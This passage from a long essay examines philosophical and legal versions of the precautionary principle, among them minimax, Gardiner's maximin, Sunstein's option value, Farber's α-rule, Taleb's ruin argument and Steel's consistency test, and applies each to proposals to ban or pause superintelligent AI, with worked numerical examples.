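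Majone accepted minimax for games in which a rational opponent gains whatever the player loses, since the opponent will try to bring about the worst result. Unlike a chemical, a superintelligent system whose aims conflicted with people's might be such an opponent, so minimax is more reasonable for deciding how to guard that system once it exists. But Majone's objection still applies to whether developers would produce a hostile system in the first place, because that uncertainty doesn't come from an opponent's choices.

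The examples are strong evidence against minimax as a general rule. They are weaker evidence against the precautionary principle, because Majone admitted that without a precise definition of the principle, he could show only that it resembles minimax. The Rio Declaration does not require governments to look only at the worst case. Some philosophers defend minimax for a much smaller class of decisions.

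### Whether ignorance has probabilities

A defender of minimax can say that it is meant for cases in which nobody knows *p*, but Majone did not believe that such cases form a separate class. He rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and with it the Commission's distinction between cases where science permits a risk assessment and cases where it does not. He thought knowledge and ignorance were two ends of a continuum, and that regulators almost always work in between. He therefore thought they should use all the information they have and give more weight to the more reliable parts.

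Majone went further and argued that even complete ignorance implies probabilities. If people have no idea which of *n* events will happen, he found it hard to avoid the conclusion that all are equally likely, each with a probability of 1/*n*. Sunstein later called this assumption arbitrary. In Majone's first example, equal probabilities give the bad event a chance of one half, so taking the risk has an expected loss of 5 and the decision-maker should accept the sure loss. But if someone who has learned nothing new about the danger divides "the bad event does not happen" into ten ways things might go well, the bad event becomes one of eleven equally likely events. The expected loss of taking the risk then falls to 10/11, and the decision-maker should take the risk.

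This is a serious weakness when the subject is superintelligence. If every listed outcome is equally probable, a list of "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" implies a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and adding more good outcomes to the list can make that chance as small as one likes. Majone's claim about the continuum does not depend on equal probabilities, and it is easier to accept. He pointed out that scientists who cannot put a number on the danger of two chemicals can often still say which is worse at the doses people receive. He also noted that the Commission contradicted itself, since its guidelines told officials to compare the "most likely" consequences of acting and not acting. An official who knew nothing about the probabilities could not say which consequences were most likely.

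### The exception for unbounded losses

Majone argues that decision theory breaks down only when there is no limit to how large losses can be, because nobody can then calculate an expected loss. His example is the threat of serious and irreversible damage in the Rio Declaration, and he accepted that the precautionary principle may be useful there. In his conclusion he went further and gave the principle a role where irreversible damage is imminent, or where scientists know too little about the causes to agree. The second case is hard to reconcile with his view that ignorance does not call for a separate rule.

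Human extinction is as serious and irreversible as damage can be, so it fits his example, but it is less clear that the loss is unbounded. The extinction of a beetle species is also irreversible, but few people would call it an infinite loss. If one counts only the people now alive, human extinction would kill about eight billion people, and the expected-loss formula still works. Suppose that a ban on AI causes 10,000 deaths a year through lost income and creates no danger of extinction itself. A one-year ban would then have a smaller expected loss than no ban if it removed more than a 1 in 800,000 chance of extinction. Majone's preferred rule can therefore support a ban at quite a low probability of extinction, even without the precautionary principle.

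The loss becomes unbounded if one also counts everyone who might live in the future and puts no limit on their number. Any chance of extinction, however small, then has an infinite expected loss. If building superintelligence and banning it both leave some chance of extinction, both have an infinite expected loss, and the formula cannot rank them. One would have to ask directly which policy makes extinction less likely. Majone offered no rule for this case. An opponent of a ban who believes superintelligence is decades away could also point to his word "imminent."

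### Hormones, peanuts and protectionism

Majone's political objections rest mainly on two disputes about food. In 1985 the European Community banned hormones in livestock farming, which also kept out American and Canadian beef. By his account, the Community's own scientific experts found that growth hormones did no significant harm if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The Commission began to reconsider the ban, but the European Parliament and the Economic and Social Council objected, and the Commission cancelled the experts' further meetings. Britain challenged the ban in the European Court of Justice and lost. By then the ban's defenders had stopped relying on health and appealed to the interests of consumers in general, a purpose that the court's Advocate General thought needed no scientific support.

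The United States and Canada took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under its agreement on food safety, a member may set stricter standards than the international ones only if a risk assessment supports them. The assessment by the Commission's experts weighed against the ban, so the Commission argued that the ban was necessary to restore consumers' confidence in beef. It also claimed that the precautionary principle was a general principle of international law that applied to the whole agreement. The WTO's appellate body replied that the principle would first need an authoritative formulation. It also found the Commission's evidence of harm too general. Science can never prove that a substance will never do harm, and the appellate body ruled that this purely theoretical uncertainty cannot justify a trade restriction.

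Majone noted that the European Court of Justice had already said much the same to Germany, when it ruled that a general worry about additives did not justify banning them in beer. He accused the Commission of a double standard, because it expected member states to support their restrictions with specific evidence but wanted the freedom to choose whatever level of protection it liked in international trade. The WTO agreement lets a country act on incomplete evidence, but only provisionally, while it looks for more. The Commission took this to mean that a measure could stay in force for as long as the data were "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and the risk seemed too high to impose on society. Majone doubted that any dispute panel could apply such a subjective test. If the science never became conclusive, a "provisional" moratorium on AI with the same condition could last indefinitely.

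The other dispute concerned aflatoxins, which cause cancer and occur in peanuts and other farm products. In the late 1990s the Commission proposed a limit of 2 parts per billion for one type, while the international guideline implied 9. Majone reports that the stricter limit would prevent 1.4 deaths from liver cancer per billion people, or less than one death a year in the European Union, where about 33,000 people died of the disease annually. World Bank economists estimated that the limit would cut nine African countries' exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the Union by 64 per cent, costing them about $700 million a year. Brazil could avoid much of its loss by exporting processed food, but the African countries could not, and they depended heavily on European buyers. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials had to examine only the overall cost "to the Community", so they could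 leave out the African farmers' losses.

The $700 million is a forecast of the standard's effect, and lost exports are not the same as lost income, because farmers can eat some of the crop or sell it at home. Even so, the cost is very large compared with the benefit. By the estimates Sunstein reported, which were for Americans, a loss of $700 million would itself cause between 14 and 100 deaths.

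The case also illustrates what Majone meant by distorted priorities. Money that a government spends on a small, poorly understood danger cannot be spent on a large, familiar one. He thought precautionary measures were especially likely to distort priorities because governments adopt them one at a time and often under political pressure. He suggested that the Commission promoted the principle anyway because it was politically weak and hoped to gain legitimacy from strict safety standards. Europeans had lost trust in their regulators after the thalidomide disaster and several food scares. Majone would have preferred independent agencies with real powers. He did not claim to have tested these explanations.

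Both disputes show that governments can misuse the principle, but not that every precaution hides another motive. The risk of misuse is a reason to demand specific evidence and to count what foreigners would lose. The aflatoxin case is an imperfect model for AI, because Europeans would have received the regulation's tiny benefit while Africans paid for it, whereas a ban that prevented human extinction would save Africans too. If the danger is not real, the two cases are more alike, since poor countries would lose whatever benefits AI might have brought them and would probably have little say in the decision.

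### Peterson's proof

Majone's formula needs probabilities, which many defenders of precaution say they do not have. The philosopher Martin Peterson tried to show that the principle fails even without them. He had co-authored Per Sandin's 2002 defence of the principle, but in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006) he claimed to prove that no version of it could be a reasonable rule for decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He explained the proof in plainer language in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007).

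The decision-maker in the proof can say that one event is likelier than another, or one outcome worse, without giving numbers. Outcomes are either fatal or non-fatal, and "fatal" simply means bad enough for the principle to apply. Peterson then set out four conditions:

- **Dominance.** An option that is at least as good as another whatever happens, and better in some case, is the better option. If a pill costs nothing and has no side effects, a sick person should take it even though it may not work.
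- **Total order.** The decision-maker can rank any two options, and the rankings are consistent, so that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **Archimedes.** If a better non-fatal outcome becomes less likely and a worse one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- **Precaution.** If two options may lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is more likely to, the other is preferable. In the more careful version, the fatal outcomes must not be negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood must be large enough to matter.

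Archimedes and Precaution conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that treatment A gives a patient a 60 per cent chance of full recovery, a 38 per cent chance of severe disability and a 2 per cent chance of death. Treatment B lowers the chance of recovery to 30 per cent but also lowers the chance of death. Archimedes implies that some reduction in the chance of death would exactly offset the lower chance of recovery, making the treatments equally good. Suppose this happens when B's chance of death is 1 per cent, which leaves a 69 per cent chance of disability. Precaution implies that B is better than A, because B is less likely to kill the patient. But B cannot be both better than A and equally good.

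At least one condition must be rejected, and Peterson thought it should be Precaution, since he regarded the others as fundamental to rational choice. He expected defenders to object that he had chosen the wrong formulation. He replied that they rarely commit to a precise one, and that until they do, their principle has no implications for what anyone should do.

Peterson still saw a use for the precautionary principle as a guide to belief. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill in the first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412. Peterson thought that a strict decision rule would prohibit most clinical trials, because nobody can discover all of a drug's effects on people without giving it to them. But if the researchers had first believed that the drug was dangerous, they might have given it to one volunteer at a time. He recommended that risk assessors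 should prefer wrongly believing that something is dangerous to wrongly believing that it is safe. In 2006 he had mentioned a reversed burden of proof as one possible reading of the principle, but he rejected it a year later, arguing that whoever makes a claim must support it. Under his approach, a government could presume that an untested AI system is dangerous and still allow it after comparing the danger with the benefits.

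### What the proof leaves standing

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepted the logic of the proof but rejected its assumptions. He objected that Peterson's decision-maker must be able to list every possible outcome, while many writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. He also objected that Peterson's version of Precaution compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a nuclear power plant is leaking, and either of two repair methods might kill the repair team. The first method would kill them in one situation, which has a probability of 14 per cent. The second would kill them in six different situations, each with a probability of about 6 per cent. Under Peterson's version the second method is preferable, because 6 is less than 14, but no cautious person would choose it, because its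 total chance of killing the team is about 36 per cent.

His most important objection concerned the Archimedes condition, which holds that a better chance of an ordinary good can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe. The point of the precautionary principle, as Peterson himself described it, is that people should avoid some outcomes even if they must give up enormous benefits. Someone who believes this has already rejected the Archimedes condition. The conflict between the two is therefore unsurprising, and a person who accepts only one of them has not contradicted herself.

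In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) maintained that he could answer every objection. But he conceded that the idea behind the Archimedes condition is at odds with the precautionary principle, a remark that Boyer-Kassem quotes in a further reply. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) withdrew part of his objection about unknown outcomes and argued that the proof only identifies where the principle departs from cost-benefit analysis. Choosing between the two then depends on what people value, not on rationality alone. This seems right, since Peterson's proof makes the refusal of every such trade explicit but does not refute someone who refuses them.

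Refusing every trade is hard to defend, because it means that no benefit could justify even a tiny increase in the chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, examined two ways of softening this position and proved that each has a drawback. One is to ignore small differences in catastrophic risk. Suppose each AI system in a series is slightly more useful and slightly more dangerous than the one before. If every increase in risk is too small to count, each system is preferable to its predecessor. But the last may be so much more dangerous than the first that the principle ranks the first above it, and the preferences are then circular.

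The other is to ignore any catastrophic risk below a fixed threshold. The risk from each of ten systems might fall below the threshold while their combined risk exceeds it, so a regulator who assessed them separately could approve a combination that she would reject as a whole. To avoid this, she would have to make a single assessment of everything she will ever consider. Stefánsson did not claim that his results apply to complete ignorance, in which nobody can say which outcomes are more likely, but he thought people were almost never in that condition.

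### Slowing AI research as a case of deep uncertainty

Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend Peterson's proof to values that people cannot compare. The philosopher Rush Stewart set out to do so in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025), using slowing AI research as an example of a decision with very uncertain consequences. Stewart did not try to say whether slowing the research would help to prevent human extinction or delay great improvements in the lives of millions, only that it might do either.

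Stewart no longer assumed that a decision-maker can rank every option or say which of any two events is more likely. The decision-maker only has to say which options are acceptable. Stewart also replaced Archimedes with a much weaker condition, that at least one option is acceptable even though it is substantially more likely than another to end in catastrophe. Under Precaution, no such option is acceptable, so the two conditions contradict each other. This result requires neither dominance nor total order.

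The proof is now so short that it does little more than restate the disagreement, but the restatement is useful because a defender of precaution can no longer reply that lives and money have no common measure. She has to claim that no benefit would make the more dangerous option acceptable. This is implausible if "catastrophe" means a thousand deaths, since people accept comparable dangers in order to drive cars, but it is much easier to believe if the word means the end of humanity.

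Stewart also proposed a way to keep some caution without giving up on weighing. His rule applies when a decision-maker cannot settle on a single probability but can rule some out. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of the remaining probabilities. From these, she chooses the option whose expected value is highest under the probability least favourable to it.

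The rule handles Majone's examples well. Suppose the probability of the bad event lies between 5 and 30 per cent. In the first example, taking the risk has an expected loss of between 0.5 and 3, against a sure loss of 1. Each option is best under some of these probabilities, so both remain in consideration, and the decision-maker accepts the sure loss because 1 is less than 3. In the second example, taking the risk has an expected loss of at most 0.33. The sure loss is never the better option, so she discards it at the start and avoids the result that made minimax look absurd. She would follow minimax in both cases only if she could not rule out a probability above about 91 per cent.

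The order of the two steps matters for AI. If every reasonable estimate of the danger were so low that building the system had the better expected value, a follower of Stewart's rule would build it. Stewart mentions an alternative by Paul Bartha and his co-authors, who put avoiding catastrophe first and expected value second. Someone following their rule could still refuse to build the system if a ban made catastrophe less likely.

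## Narrower principles for catastrophic harm

Several philosophers and lawyers accepted much of this criticism but still wanted a rule for the worst dangers. They proposed principles that apply only to catastrophes, or only under certain conditions, so that a government does not have to guard against everything at once. Each proposal faces Clarke's dilemma, that a principle is either contradictory or too weak to halt research.

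### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

In 2006, Stephen Gardiner defended maximin for a small class of decisions. In his example, a person who chooses option A will either receive $100 or get shot, while option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows how likely any of these outcomes is. Maximin favours B, whose worst outcome is far milder, and most people would surely agree.

Gardiner took his conditions from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. He thought they would compare the worst positions that each set of principles allowed, because three unusual things were true of their choice. Gardiner adopted these three conditions and added a fourth, the last in this list:

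- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
- She cares little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- The options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept.
- The threats are credible.

The example meets all four conditions, since an extra $50 is not worth the danger of a bullet. Gardiner thought that climate change met them too, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. He said much the same about genetically modified crops. Sunstein doubted that anyone should care "very little" about the cost of following maximin on climate change, which would make energy far more expensive and push people into poverty. He also thought that the example of modified crops had become less convincing over time. The usefulness of Gardiner's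 conditions depends on how well someone can judge whether they hold.

Human extinction from AI is an outcome that people could hardly accept. The condition that people care little about the gains they give up is much harder to meet, because someone who expects AI to cure cancer would care about losing that cure. But someone who wants to ban only superintelligence can argue that less capable AI would supply most of the cures, so the ban would sacrifice relatively little. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a narrow ban better than a broad one. This gives its followers a reason to stop short of banning all AI research, which Majone thought people who rely on caution alone lack.

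Maximin also requires comparing the worst outcome of AI development with the worst outcome of a ban. If the ban's worst outcome is a pandemic that kills everyone and that a superintelligent system could have stopped, the two outcomes are equally bad and maximin favors neither policy. A follower of Gardiner could break the tie only by showing that one of the two threats is not credible.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner's paper *A Core Precautionary Principle* and disputes his claim that the principle matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank them as weaker or stronger. A captain in fog, for instance, might slow down, post a lookout or steer further from the coast. The argument is probably right about everyday caution, but it is a weaker objection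 to Gardiner's principle as a guide to a few extreme decisions. A legislator voting on a ban needs some way of deciding, even if sailors manage with a collection of habits.

### Sunstein's principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein also proposed replacements for the strong version he had attacked. His principle for irreversible harm is based on the financial option, which an investor buys to have the right, but not the obligation, to make a purchase later. A government that postpones an irreversible step similarly gives up some benefits now so that it can decide later, when it may know more. Sunstein thought governments should be willing to make this trade.

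A hypothetical example shows how much value a government should be willing to lose by delaying an AI system. Suppose the system is worth +100 if it is safe and -1,000 if it is not, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe. The expected value of building it now is 0.95 × 100 - 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours building it. But suppose researchers could find out during a five-year halt whether the system is safe. The developers would then build it only if it was, and the expected value would rise to 95, before subtracting any loss from the delay. The government should accept the halt if that loss is less than 50. If the researchers had only an even chance of finding the answer, the halt would be worth 25, and it would be worth nothing if they had no chance.

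Option value is a good argument for a moratorium that people use for research, but a poor one for a permanent ban, because an option has no value if nobody may ever use it. The argument also has to account for the irreversible losses a halt can cause. People may die for lack of a medicine that the halt delayed, and a country that falls behind its rivals may not catch up.

Under the mildest form of Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm, officials count an unlikely catastrophe at its full expected loss, which people often fail to do. Under a stricter form, they spend more than the expected loss to prevent it, as a householder pays more for fire insurance than she can expect to get back. The strictest form is maximin, which Sunstein reserved for special cases.

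He set out those cases in an article on the rule. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. But he found it attractive under four conditions:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- They are highly improbable, but so bad that their expected loss is still large.
- The probabilities have "fat tails", so that very bad outcomes are likelier than merely bad ones.
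- Officials face Knightian uncertainty.

Under either of the first two conditions, conventional cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating the worst case, in which case maximin adds nothing. Maximin could change the decision under the other two, but there Sunstein hesitated to apply it if the precaution was very expensive or would eliminate very large gains. He was particularly cautious about technologies that might produce "miracles", meaning extraordinarily good outcomes of low or unknown probability. AI is an obvious candidate. If its worst case is extinction and its best case is the end of most disease, looking only at the worst case ignores a possibility that may be at least as likely.

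### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein later defended maximin under Knightian uncertainty against four objections, using AI as one of his examples. One objection is that the rule is trivial, because people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if doing so costs them a dollar. Real precautions require giving up much more, and Sunstein accepted that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He concluded that Gardiner's condition about caring little for the gains must be too strict if maximin has any use in such cases.

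Economists have long objected, much as Majone did, that anyone who follows maximin must be infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein replied that the objection assumes people can assign probabilities, while maximin is for people who cannot. He conceded that the objection may succeed if people know that the probability lies in a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 per cent.

Other economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. They argue that anyone who makes a choice acts as if she had assigned probabilities. Sunstein answered that one could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this would not show that the dogs knew the odds. He thought nobody had a sound basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

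The objection Sunstein took most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare, since officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 1 to 5 per cent. He agreed, but he thought that exotic cases of pure uncertainty do arise and that people are living with some of them now.

Officials can sometimes decide whether to ban a technology without knowing how likely each outcome is. In one of Sunstein's examples, a new technology, which might be some use of AI, costs $500 million and has benefits between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake, since even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. Sunstein called this break-even analysis. It works here because the costs are fixed and the technology cannot cause a catastrophe. If the possible costs run from nothing to human extinction, and the benefits from nothing to trillions of dollars, the ranges overlap and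 officials can't use the method to decide, as Sunstein acknowledged.

For such cases he suggested asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option leads to 10 at best and -5 at worst, and another to 15 at best and -6 at worst. Maximin favours the first. But if the difference between -5 and -6 hardly matters and the difference between 10 and 15 is large, the second is more sensible. If the extra unit of loss is a matter of life and death, maximin looks much better.

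He also imagined a society facing perhaps 20 catastrophic dangers of unknown probability and many lesser dangers that it knew were likely. If it spent all it could to eliminate even one of the catastrophic dangers, it might have nothing left to prevent a very bad outcome that had a 90 per cent chance of happening. This is the most practical reason not to use maximin for every catastrophe anyone can describe. Sunstein nevertheless concluded that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He included AI among such cases but did not say that the measures should amount to a ban.

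If the case for caution depends on not knowing the probabilities, it weakens once someone estimates them well. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds, as a homeowner does when buying insurance at a known price against a known risk. On that view, a reliable estimate that AI had a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction would not end the argument for precaution. The paper also supports rules that give worst cases more attention without ignoring other outcomes.

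### Farber's weight on the worst case

The legal scholar Daniel Farber proposed a rule of this kind, the α-precautionary principle. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, thought that a decision-maker without reliable probabilities should answer three questions. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider? What is the worst? And how pessimistic should one be in balancing them? The last answer is a number, α, between 0 and 1. Each option then gets a score:

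score = α × (value of its worst case) + (1 - α) × (value of its best case)

Only the worst case counts if α is 1, which makes the rule maximin, and only the best case counts if α is 0. Farber liked the method because politicians and the public can understand it, and because it exposes a value judgement that experts might otherwise hide in a technical model. He suggested that a central office could set standard values of α so that government agencies would not differ too much in their pessimism.

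Farber applied the rule to climate change. He assumed the worst case was the collapse of the world economy, a loss of about $1,000 trillion, and generously assumed the best case was a $1 trillion gain from warming. He set α at 0.01, which gives the best case 99 times as much weight as the worst. Doing nothing still produced a weighted loss of about $9 trillion (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1). Even someone this optimistic should therefore pay a great deal to reduce emissions.

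He reached a milder conclusion about nanotechnology. Its benefits might include cancer treatments, clean water and better renewable energy, so he thought the principle would probably not justify trying to stop research. It would justify safety studies and, until more was known, restrictions on uses that might expose the public. This may not be a good precedent for allowing AI research, because the worst cases he discussed for nanotechnology mainly involved toxicity. AI may have benefits as large as nanotechnology's, but its worst case may be at least as bad as that of climate change.

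Suppose that building a superintelligent system scores +100 at best and -1,000 at worst, while banning it scores +10 at best and -20 at worst. The score for building is then 100 - 1,100α, and the score for banning is 10 - 30α. Banning scores higher when α is above 90 ÷ 1,070, or about 0.08. The last column of the table shows what happens if a ban could also end in a catastrophe scored at -1,000, such as a pandemic that the system would have prevented.

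| Weight on the worst case (α) | Build | Ban, worst case -20 | Ban, worst case -1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 8.5 | -40.5 |
| 0.1 | -10 | 7 | -91 |
| 0.5 | -450 | -5 | -495 |
| 1 | -1,000 | -20 | -1,000 |

If a ban's worst case is as bad as the worst case of building AI, building scores higher at every α below 1 because its best case is better, and the two tie at α = 1. Even the most pessimistic person would then have no reason to support a ban. In the version of the example that leaves out the pandemic, a fairly optimistic person would support one. The decision to count the pandemic therefore matters much more than the choice of α.

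This is a serious weakness in the rule. Suppose building the system had a 50% chance of leading to extinction, and banning it had a one-in-a-million chance. Both options have the same worst case, so the rule favours building, although almost anyone would prefer the ban. Farber could answer that a one-in-a-million outcome is not plausible enough to consider. But then the result depends on where he draws that line, because an outcome just above it gets the full weight α and one just below it gets none. People who can say even roughly that one catastrophe is more likely than another should use that information, but his formula gives them no way to do so.

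### Taleb and repeated risks of ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk best known for *The Black Swan*, thought that weighing harms against benefits was the wrong response to certain dangers. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) wanted to confine the principle to "ruin", meaning total and irreversible loss. A gambler who loses his whole fortune cannot win it back, because he has nothing left to bet. For a species, ruin is extinction. They said that proponents of an action suspected of risking ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

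Their main argument concerns repetition. A person who accepts one small chance of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept the next. If each exposure has a probability *p* of ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin after *n* of them is:

1 - (1 - *p*)ⁿ

Taleb and colleagues used the example of a risk of one in ten thousand. The formula gives these results:

| Exposures | Chance of ruin |
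|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

They concluded that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. The table does not support this for a single exposure, or even for a hundred. Its figures also depend on the risk never falling. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next, the combined risk would always stay below one in five thousand. Repetition is therefore a strong argument against a policy of approving every small risk, but a much weaker one against taking a particular risk once. How strongly it applies to building superintelligence depends on how many systems developers build and whether they get better at making them safe.

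Their other argument does apply to a single exposure. They measured harm by its duration as well as its size, so permanent harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) gives a counterexample. Physicists plan an experiment that could provide cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole and destroying the Earth. The post favours going ahead. If one counts only the eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of a life, which cheap, clean energy would surely outweigh. Anyone who still refuses has to explain why they accept the extinction risks of burning coal or keeping nuclear weapons.

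### Which dangers are systemic

To keep the principle from forbidding everything, Taleb and colleagues distinguished local harm from systemic harm, which spreads. They said crossing a road does not call for the principle, because one pedestrian's death does not cause anyone else's. A reactor accident mostly harms the surrounding region, so they thought cost-benefit analysis was adequate for small-scale nuclear power. Genetically modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control, so they wanted severe limits on these crops.

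They connected this distinction with fat tails. No person weighs as much as ten average adults, so one person hardly affects the total weight of a crowd. But one billionaire can own more than everyone else in the crowd put together. Some harms are distributed like wealth. When the parts of a system depend closely on one another, as banks did before the crash of 2008, a single failure can do more damage than all the earlier ones combined, so years of calm are poor evidence that the system is safe.

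The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) was sceptical of rules about the burden of proof, but he found this part of the argument the most useful. He agreed that policymakers should treat systemic risks, which strike everyone at once, such as an asteroid, differently from risks that strike people separately, such as car crashes. AI would probably count as systemic, because software can be copied in seconds and millions of people use the same systems.

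Critics replied that the category includes almost everything alive. Grist's *Dealing with the rational fear about GMOs and global catastrophe* points out that any organism that can reproduce, spread and evolve might in principle cause ruin. About 2.5 billion years ago, microbes began producing oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth, and a mass extinction followed. This is a counterexample to the argument by Taleb and colleagues that nature tests its changes locally and eliminates the dangerous ones. Conventional plant breeding also makes new organisms, so following the principle consistently would mean stopping it, and people would starve. Grist concludes that the useful question is whether one kind of breeding is riskier than another, and that answering it requires biologists as well as experts on probability.

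The same article gives AI as an example of something that would deserve precaution, since one can imagine a system that copies itself and takes over the world. The objection about ordinary farming may not apply to superintelligence, because people have always had to plant seeds but have never needed a machine more intelligent than themselves. An advocate of a ban could accept the critics' whole argument about crops and still regard superintelligence as an unusual risk that people can decline.

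A more general objection is that declining a new technology may not be safe either. In *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the economist Jayson Lusk cited the writer Stuart Hayashi, who compared the precautionary argument to an experiment without a control group. Lusk said the important question is how much riskier modified crops are than the alternatives. *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019), from Conjectures and Refutations, makes a similar point, drawing on the physicist David Deutsch. Existing knowledge contains mistakes, some of which could destroy civilisation, and people can correct them only by creating new knowledge. The Black Death killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europeans centuries before genetic engineering existed.

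The arithmetic of repeated risks can even favour building a dangerous system. Suppose humanity faces a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction every year from causes other than AI. Over 10,000 years, this adds up to 63 per cent. Building a superintelligent system might carry a one-time 10 per cent chance of extinction but, if it goes well, cut the yearly risk to one in a million. The total over the same period would then be about 11 per cent. These figures are invented, and the result depends entirely on the assumption that the system would make people so much safer.

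Taleb and colleagues would distrust that assumption. They compared promoting modified crops as a cure for famine to recommending Russian roulette as a way out of poverty. They thought that adding a new technology to solve a problem usually creates unexpected problems, and they preferred to remove the source of a danger. The comparison is persuasive about famine, which has other remedies and would not end humanity, but less so if going without the technology also risks extinction. Their advice only partly fits a ban on AI. Stopping a training run removes a source of danger, but a worldwide ban would need inspectors and enforcement powers, which are the kind of additions they distrusted.

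### Steel's two requirements

The philosopher Daniel Steel set two requirements for any precaution. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also forbid it. Efficiency requires that a government choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

Steel's consistency requirement turns the paradox that Sunstein and Manson found into a test. Consider a version that restricts any activity for which scientists have described a plausible way to cause extinction. If they have described how a superintelligent system might escape control, this version recommends restricting the system. A careful user then applies the same standard to the restriction. A ban on AI might remove the only defence against a pandemic, though it would not cause one. The user must decide whether removing a defence counts as causing harm, and whether any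 evidence suggests that other defences would fail.

The requirement matters for the legal case for regulating AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the human right to life therefore obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. They write that experts disagree about the probability but generally agree that it is above zero. A principle that required only a probability above zero would fail Steel's test, because the probability that a restriction on AI somehow leads to extinction is also above zero. But they also cite other evidence, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war. A principle that required this degree of expert concern could pass the test, provided experts were not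 equally worried about the restriction.

Steel's efficiency requirement helps answer Majone's complaint that caution, applied consistently, leads to zero tolerance of risk. If a ban on superintelligence protects people as well as a ban on all AI research, the government must choose the narrower ban, and if a cap on computation protects them equally well, it should choose the cap. The requirement is less useful when a broader measure is slightly safer but has much greater drawbacks, because the government then has to decide how much the extra safety is worth.

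Steel also thought that critics set up a false choice between weak and strong versions. The weak version bars governments from using decision procedures under which uncertainty always leads to inaction, but it was never meant to choose a policy. Choosing a policy requires a specific harm condition, knowledge condition and remedy, and those can be demanding without being contradictory. This is a good answer to Clarke's claim that a consistent principle must be too weak to justify a halt, though it doesn't show that any particular halt is justified.

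### The price of escaping Clarke's dilemma

Gardiner's principle avoids the dilemma because it is consistent and strong enough to justify a ban. However, it does not apply if the benefits of AI are large, and many opponents of a ban think they are enormous. The principle can therefore persuade people who already expect little from superintelligence, but it gives those who expect a great deal no reason to change their minds.

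Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm is also consistent, but it can't justify a permanent ban. It can justify a long moratorium only while people are learning something that might change the decision. The milder forms of his principle for catastrophic harm are consistent because they amount to careful cost-benefit analysis, which can still favour a ban. Farber's rule is consistent too and can easily recommend a ban, but its user has to ignore how likely the outcomes are once they seem plausible enough to consider.

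The rule proposed by Taleb and colleagues avoids the contradiction that Clarke described only if just one of the options risks ruin. If building AI and banning it both carry a genuine risk of extinction, the rule forbids both. Steel's requirements prevent this, because they rule out any version of the principle that forbids its own remedy. But whether any version meets those requirements in the case of AI depends on evidence about both the catastrophe that a superintelligent system might cause and the one that might happen because nobody had built it.

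## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

People who campaign for a ban on superintelligence point to the warnings of AI researchers and want governments to act before anyone has proved those warnings right. They seldom argue from Gardiner's conditions or Steel's requirements.

Their demands have become stricter over time. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

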